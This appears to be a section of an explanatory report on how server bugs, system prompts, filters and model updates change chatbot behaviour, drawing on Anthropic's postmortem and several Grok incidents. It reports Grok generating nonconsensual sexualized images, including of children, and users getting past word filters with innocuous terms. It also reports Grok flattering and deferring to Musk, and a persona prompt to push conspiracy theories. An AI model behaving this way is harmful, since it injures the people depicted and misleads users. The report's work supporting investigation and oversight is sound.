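### Faults on the servers

API users were also exposed to the failures of the previous summer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs in the infrastructure that runs Claude. These bugs affected answers even when the weights and the context were correct. In the notation used earlier, the servers were drawing answers from a distorted version of p_θ.

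The first bug, on 5 August 2025, sent 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer contexts. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this worse, and in the worst hour 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Even a rate of 0.8% can affect many users. If each request were routed independently, someone who sent 44 requests would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. But the routing was "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong server tended to stay there, and some people got far more bad answers than others.

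The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that hardly ever fit the context. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer.

The third affected how the servers choose each token. Claude normally draws from the most probable tokens, taking just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 99%. To find them quickly, the servers used an approximate search. It was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, but a compiler bug sometimes made it lose the most likely one. If the lost token is t* and everything else works normally, any other token t that remains has a new probability of about

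p(t) / (1 − p(t*))

If "Paris" had a probability of 97% and "Lyon" 1%, dropping "Paris" would raise "Lyon" to 33%. A workaround had hidden this fault since December 2024, until engineers removed it, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on things like whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The company promised more sensitive evaluations that would run continuously on the live servers. Those would have been little help in April 2026, when the faults were in Claude Code and one of them appeared only after an hour of inactivity.

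Grok may also have had a server fault in August 2026, when some replies from its Lite version turned into strings of unrelated words. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company attributed the problem to a "rare temporary generation glitch". TecnoAndroid's *Grok impazzisce sul web*, however, reports that those words came from the bot itself and that xAI gave no technical details, so the cause remains undocumented.

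### Competence and values

In all of Anthropic's cases, the documented harm was to Claude's competence. Claude wrote worse code, repeated itself, forgot its plans and produced stray characters. Neither postmortem mentions any increase in dishonesty, flattery or help with dangerous requests.

That is somewhat reassuring, but neither postmortem includes safety test results from the affected periods. Damage to competence is also easier to notice than damage to safety behavior. A programming task may need 50 correct steps in a row. If the chance of getting each step right falls from 99% to 98%, the chance of finishing without an error falls from 61% to 36%. Refusing an obviously harmful request may take only one sound judgment, so the same small fault would rarely affect the result.

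Some of these faults could in principle also affect a model's values. Deleted reasoning might include the conclusion that a command would destroy a customer's data. The compiler bug could have affected refusals. Suppose a model would begin its response to a harmful request with "I", as in "I can't help with that", 96% of the time and with "Sure" 2% of the time. If the bug removed "I" from the options, the chance of "Sure" would rise to 50%. The model could still refuse in the next sentence, but it would be less likely to after that opening. Nobody has reported such a case.

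A fault in the harness can make a model act against its trained tendencies without changing those tendencies, though in Anthropic's cases this risk is so far only theoretical. The company's new rules require broad evaluations of prompt changes, but it didn't say in its postmortem whether these include safety tests.

### What Grok's image tools allowed

In December 2025, xAI's filters and product permissions failed, and the failure clearly involved values. People on X replied to photographs of strangers with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok publicly posted the edited pictures, some of which showed children.

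The fullest account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation under the country's privacy law. It describes how xAI gradually expanded what users could do. In March 2025 xAI let the Grok account on X generate images, and about a month later it let the account edit them. In July it introduced Grok Imagine, a model that was better at preserving a person's face. On 23–24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those other people had posted.

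xAI had deliberately allowed some sexual content by introducing a "Spicy" mode in August 2025. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reported widespread concern at the time about a generator that "actively celebrates" its lack of guardrails. xAI's rules banned pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualization of children. Grok therefore violated xAI's own policy, as the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk company bot apologizes for sharing sexualized images of children* pointed out.

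The button made such edits easier, but it may not have been the main cause of the flood. It sent users to Grok's separate website, while most of the reported abuse came from users tagging the Grok account on X, which had been able to edit images for months. The Los Angeles Times cites Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated material, as saying that the flood began when adult performers asked Grok for sexualized pictures of themselves as advertising, and other users then began requesting similar pictures of people who had not agreed.

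xAI had also underestimated what public posting would add. Its privacy assessment rated the risk of sexualized deepfakes as low. The company saw no need to assess the Grok account separately, because the account was only "an alternative means of access" to existing services. But a picture made in the app stays private unless the user shares it, while the account publishes its pictures in a thread where the person shown, and everyone else, can see them.

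The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimates that Grok made about 3 million sexualized deepfakes between 29 December and 8 January, more than 23,000 of them showing children. The commissioner cites this estimate without endorsing it.

### The restrictions that followed

Before the scandal, xAI's technical safeguards included lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images and filters on requests and outputs, some of which looked for words such as "child". The lists don't include newly generated images. Word filters are easy to evade, and the companies told the commissioner that users got past the safeguards with harmless-looking words such as "paint" or "floss".

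X and xAI began investigating on 28 December. On 8 January 2026 xAI blocked sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people on the Grok account and limited the account's image tools to paying subscribers. It extended the block to its other Grok products on 14 January. X said in a statement carried by the broadcaster DW that the ban on editing images to show real people in revealing clothing applied to all users. X blocked users from generating such images from scratch only in places where it was illegal.

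The restrictions helped, though estimates of how much vary. The research group AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in over half of the Grok images it sampled from late December, and in nearly 10% by 13–14 January. X reported that violations had fallen by about half, but the commissioner objected that the baseline was unknown. The AI Forensics figures are more informative, but they include harmless beach pictures and measure the share of images rather than the number.

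Results also differed between products. In a test by nine Reuters reporters, carried by LexisNexis, Grok's public account no longer produced as many images, but the Grok chatbot still complied with requests. In June the commissioner found that xAI had not shown that its safeguards worked. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, said that by October the company had also blocked people with UK internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic images in the standalone service. Ofcom had not yet reached a decision in its own investigation of X.

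### Whether the model had learned to refuse

Nothing public shows whether or how xAI trained Grok's models to refuse these requests. The safeguards that xAI listed for the commissioner don't include refusal training, but the list ends with "amongst others", so xAI may still have used it.

The Reuters test is more revealing because the reporters warned Grok that the people in the pictures were vulnerable or would be humiliated. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) adds that they sometimes said outright that the subjects had not consented. Grok still made the images. Any trained refusal was therefore too weak to work even when the request itself contained the objection. The language model may also have passed the image model only a brief description that left out the warning.

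The episode is therefore a poor example of software overriding trained alignment, because Grok may have had little trained resistance to override. Training could not have solved the whole problem either, since Spicy mode allowed sexual images of adults and a photograph doesn't show whether its subject agreed to an edit. But xAI's rules allowed no sexualized images of children, so a model could have learned to refuse those without interfering with any permitted feature. xAI would need to test its models with the filters switched off to find out whether Grok had learned to do so.

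## Working out from outside which part changed

People outside a company can narrow down why its chatbot changed by asking it the same question through different products and on different dates, reading any prompts the company publishes, and requesting its records. They can't switch off the company's filters or see its live system prompt. It is also easy to read too much into the results of these methods, as a study of Grok from 2025 and 2026 illustrates.

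### One claim in four rounds

A chat on X prompted the study by Scarso and colleagues. Grok had given a skeptical answer about a plan to extend the EU's Erasmus student exchange to North Africa, and then cited Frank Salter, a former biologist who argues for ethnonationalism. Mainstream evolutionary biologists reject his argument.

The researchers wrote a statement in Salter's style. It begins with the accepted idea that evolution favors helping relatives and ends by claiming that migration and mixing create pressure to keep populations distinct. The researchers told each model to act as an impartial scientific evaluator, ignore politics and morals, and reply with a single whole number from 0 (completely unreliable) to 100 (fully supported by scientific consensus).

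The models also rated two control statements under the same instructions. One described natural selection, and its average scores were between 95 and 100. The other said that children inherit the muscles their parents build through exercise, and its average scores were between 0 and 5. A high score for the ethnonationalist claim therefore can't come from a model that rates everything highly.

Scripts sent each statement through the API 20 to 30 times. On the websites the researchers typed the questions by hand, with two accounts per model and a new chat for every run. These are Grok's average scores for the ethnonationalist claim:

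| Round | Model tested | API | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October – 3 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 24.8 | 33.2 (from 10 to 92) |
| 8–11 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 24.8 | 71.0 (from 70 to 75) |
| 23–24 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.8 | 71.7 |
| 14–15 February 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.0 | 5.5 (from 0 to 42) |

In the third round, the researchers also tested many other models through the API. Grok 4 Fast scored 70.0, Grok 3 scored 30.0, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored between 15 and 45. Scarso and colleagues say Grok's Fast models scored two to five times higher than all others. This slightly overstates the gap, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 45.

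### A new prompt or a new model

The website's jump from 33.2 to 71.0 in early November was too large to be chance. If each round had 15 web runs, as some later ones did, the difference is almost five times its standard error. Scarso and colleagues attribute the jump to a "silent patch" and say they don't know why xAI made it. The only evidence for a prompt change is secondhand. They mention that on 7 November Musk retweeted a post that cited internal xAI sources about an update to Grok's system prompts.

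A change of weights is a better-documented candidate. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company ran a "silent rollout" of early versions of that model from 1 to 14 November, sending them a growing share of traffic on its website, on X and in its apps. The second round of tests took place in the middle of this period, so the website could have been running different weights while still displaying the name "Grok 4".

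The API score stayed at 24.8, but this doesn't show which part changed. VentureBeat reported that Grok 4.1 reached the API only on 19 November, so programmers who requested Grok 4 before then would have got the old model regardless of any change on the website.

Let F(θ, c) be the average score from weights θ with context c, leaving aside settings and filters. The gap between the website and the API is then the sum of two effects:

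F(θ_web, c_web) − F(θ_API, c_API) = [F(θ_web, c_API) − F(θ_API, c_API)] + [F(θ_web, c_web) − F(θ_web, c_API)]

The first bracket is the effect of different weights, and the second is the effect of the website's prompt and other context. Outsiders can measure only the total, which was 46.2 points in the second round. How it divides depends on which model the website was running:

| Model behind the website | Effect of the weights | Effect of the website's context |
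|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0 | +46.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | +45.2 | +1.0 |
| Early Grok 4.1, if it scored like Grok 4.1 Fast | +50.0 | −3.8 |

A change of model explains the website's score of 71.0 better than a change of prompt. Both newer models scored 70 or more through the API, so either could have produced that score with little effect from the prompt. A prompt edit alone would have had to raise Grok 4's score by 46 points and, by coincidence, bring it close to the newer models' scores. xAI may also have changed the model and the prompt together, since companies often write a new prompt for a new model.

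The steady scores are hard to explain this way, because xAI described the rollout as gradual. If each chat had a 50% chance of reaching the new model, the chance of 15 in a row reaching it would be about 1 in 33,000. But if xAI assigned the model by account at the same odds, the chance that both of the researchers' accounts had it would be 1 in 4.

The erratic scores of the first round are harder to explain. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast* (2025) says that the website's Auto mode sent difficult questions to that model, so the researchers may have received answers from two models. An average of 33.2 would require about 19% of the answers to come from Grok 4 Fast. That mix would give a standard deviation of about 18 points, but the researchers measured 30.6, and neither model gave a score near 92 through the API. Something else, perhaps more randomness in the website's settings, must have added to the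 variation.

### How much lies in the weights

The API usually leaves out the consumer product's system prompt, so scores of 70 to 75 there suggest that the Fast models' weights favored the claim. But xAI says that Grok 4 Fast uses the same weights with and without extended reasoning, "steered via system prompts". Some of xAI's text therefore seems to accompany API requests, and programmers may not see all of it.

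Grok 4 Fast is a useful natural experiment because its reasoning and non-reasoning modes use the same weights. It scored 70.0 without reasoning and 54.0 with it, so changing the mode moved the score by 16 points. Even the lower score was above that of every competing model, which is fair evidence that training contributed.

But it is evidence about only one claim in one wording. The API tests used the setting with the least randomness, and Grok 4 Fast answered 70 all 20 times, so repeating the question was little more informative than asking once. Testing twenty paraphrases, or twenty different pseudo-scientific claims, would have been a better use of the same effort. The statement also mixes accepted biology with unsupported conclusions, and the model could have answered 70 in a poor attempt to average the two.

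The API is not a fixed reference point either. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.3 through the API in the first round and 40.0 in the third, under the same version name. Google may have changed something without changing the name, or the researchers may have changed their procedure after the first two rounds, which were exploratory.

### Zeros and refusals

By February 2026 this had reversed, and the website gave mostly zeros while the API still gave 75. Since the API score was the same, the API model's weights probably had not changed, and the cause was probably on the website's side. xAI's launch page calls the consumer model "Grok 4.1", not "Grok 4.1 Fast", so the two products may never have run identical weights.

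Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a breakdown rather than a judgment, partly because the website's reasoning modes gave moderate scores with explanations while the default mode gave bare numbers. This is weak evidence because the researchers had told every model to give only a number, so a model following that instruction would also write a bare zero if it rated the claim as worthless. Their better evidence is a run in which Grok answered 40 and then added a 0.

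Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the claim in all 15 runs on the website, on the grounds that a number would lend it scientific credibility, but rated it 25 every time through the API. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 API runs in November, and the researchers left those refusals out of its average of 17.5. A repeated test therefore has to count refusals separately, or a model that stops refusing can appear unchanged.

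Outsiders could also have tested whether the system prompt was enough to cause Claude's refusals. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its website, so they could have added the right one to an API request for Opus 4.1. If the model still answered 25, the cause would probably be something Anthropic doesn't publish.

### What published prompts are worth

In May 2025, The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reported that xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies with public system prompts. A prompt's edit history lets outsiders date a change and read its exact wording. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) uses Anthropic's edit history to show that Claude's instructions on fiction changed within months, from allowing some sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic content.

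They also show a week of edits to Grok's prompt after the antisemitic posts of July 2025. On 15 July, for example, xAI deleted a passage that gave Grok a dry sense of humor, allowed vulgarity and told it never to "parrot the crap from context". The last instruction, which had been in place for only days, looks like an attempt to stop Grok from copying hostile threads.

A public history is good evidence of what a company was willing to publish, but the live product may use different text. In July 2025 it evidently did, since one of the lines xAI blamed was missing from the public history. Publication can also be incomplete. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website revealed instructions for several characters, including one told to convince users of conspiracy theories. Testing Grok's default character would provide little evidence of how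 the conspiracy character behaves.

Outsiders can check a published prompt by asking the chatbot to print its instructions, as users did in February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin of xAI told them afterward he was glad the company kept the prompts open. But a chatbot's failure to print its instructions doesn't prove that the company is hiding them. When a user of Grok 4 Heavy got only a message that it couldn't show its prompt, Willison at first took this as a sign that xAI was hiding it. He later added that the website might have failed to display the prompt's formatting tags.

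A behavioral check is more reliable. A tester can run the same model through the API, with and without the published prompt, and compare the answers with the product's. If the odd behavior appears only with the prompt, the prompt is enough to cause it. If it appears only in the product, the tester should suspect an unpublished instruction, retrieved text, a filter or different weights. The hardest part is confirming that the API and the product use the same model, as the November test shows.

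### Grok's praise of Musk

All of these problems came up at once later that November, when Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly on X. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* says Grok called him the "undisputed pinnacle of holistic fitness" and described him as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Einstein. The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* reports that Grok also said Musk would be better than Jesus at resurrection.

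Musk wrote that users had manipulated Grok through "adversarial prompting". Some had certainly tried. The Verge found that Grok would, if pressed, declare Musk the best in the world at drinking urine. But The Daily Beast noted that many of the questions were open-ended and that Grok seemed to praise Musk without being led to. Adversarial prompting also doesn't explain why the praise appeared that week, although a few funny replies could have led thousands of people to try to get more.

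The manipulation was easy to trace in August 2026, when Grok posted accusations against Musk in capital letters. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026) attributed the posts to text in users' own profiles, which anyone could read.

New weights are another possible cause, since xAI had launched Grok 4.1 on 17 November, about three days before the story broke. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a test in which a user suggests a wrong answer, for example that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen. Grok 4 gave sycophantic answers 7% of the time, while Grok 4.1 did so 19% of the time with reasoning and 23% without. xAI had trained the new model partly for style and personality, using other AI models as judges, and users preferred it to its predecessor in about 65% of blind comparisons. This pattern closely resembles that of GPT-4o's update.

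However, the test measures deference to the person asking, and most of the questions to Grok about LeBron James came from people other than Elon Musk. xAI also ran the test with the production system prompt, so the figures combine the effects of the prompt and the weights. Early versions of Grok 4.1 had been answering people on X since the start of the month, apparently without a wave of such posts.

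The published prompts don't show which change was responsible either. The Verge found that xAI had updated them three days earlier, at about the time it launched the model, so the timing doesn't distinguish the two changes. xAI added instructions banning "snarky one-liners" and telling Grok not to base its answers on Musk's stated beliefs, but neither clearly explains the praise.

The most useful clue is that the private chatbot responded differently. When The Verge asked it to compare Musk with James, its answer was that James had "a significantly better physique". If both products were running Grok 4.1, the cause was probably something specific to X, such as an unpublished instruction, the threads or the posts Grok retrieved. But one question is a very small sample, and nobody outside xAI knows which version answered it.

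Grok also had a record of deferring to Musk without being told to, as when Grok 4 searched for his opinions in July. Outsiders had learned about that habit by varying their questions. The Decoder reported that Grok looked up Musk's views on abortion but not on the best type of mango, and that it gave a fuller answer with a range of sources when a question began "Who should one" instead of "Who do you".

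The same approach would have tested Musk's explanation, that adversarial prompting was to blame. Someone could have asked the bot on X neutral questions in fresh threads, first about Musk and then about another billionaire. If Grok flattered only Musk, adversarial prompting couldn't be the main cause. The test wouldn't have shown whether the favoritism came from the weights or from a hidden instruction. xAI was already deleting the replies, so anyone relying on the original posts had to work quickly.

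### What users know

Most people who see a chatbot misbehave never run such tests. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 users about system prompts and found that they overwhelmingly wanted to see them. The users also wanted some control over the prompts, though how much depended on what a given instruction governed. The researchers warn that people may attribute behavior to the model's nature when a line in its prompt caused it. The Grok tests show that it is just as easy to mistake a change of model for a change of prompt.

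Researchers can also misreport what a company said had changed. Neumann and colleagues write that xAI blamed Grok's racist posts of July 2025 on "unauthorized changes" to its prompt, but xAI gave that explanation for Grok's South Africa replies in May. It blamed the July posts on a software update that restored old instructions. The two explanations are easy to confuse when the only records are press reports and posts on X.

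### What an incident record would need

Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news articles and voluntary reports, which rarely include the prompts or the model version. They recommend that an incident report give the exact model and system version, the settings used, and a redacted log of the model's inputs and outputs. Developers should keep the complete logs, along with records of changes to training and software, and show them to investigators on request. In serious cases, investigators might also need access to the same model in the same environment to rerun the incident.

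To explain Grok's changing scores and its praise of Musk, the most important records would be these:

| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Model version behind each answer | Whether the website's score jumped because xAI switched models |
| Full context, including retrieved posts | Whether users or a hidden instruction prompted the praise |
| Dated history of the live prompt | Whether the published copy was accurate |
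| Settings and filter logs | Whether the zeros of February came from the model |

Outsiders have part of such a record for earlier incidents. For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from threads involving Grok on X between March and early October 2025. Someone could use these to estimate how often Grok brought up South Africa in each hour of 14 May. But the public version contains post identifiers and annotations, not the text, which users have to fetch from X, so they probably can't retrieve posts that xAI has deleted. The collection also ends a few weeks before Grok's praise of Musk.

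The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. Under a draft of the accompanying code of practice, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, these reports would include the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause. The reports go to the authorities, and a model flattering its company's owner probably would not count as a serious incident.

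Delay is another obstacle. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Scarso and colleagues published in July 2026, eight months after the jump in Grok's scores, and under a policy like Anthropic's the conversations would have been deleted long before then. Privacy is a good reason to delete users' messages, but not old system prompts or a list of which model ran on which day.
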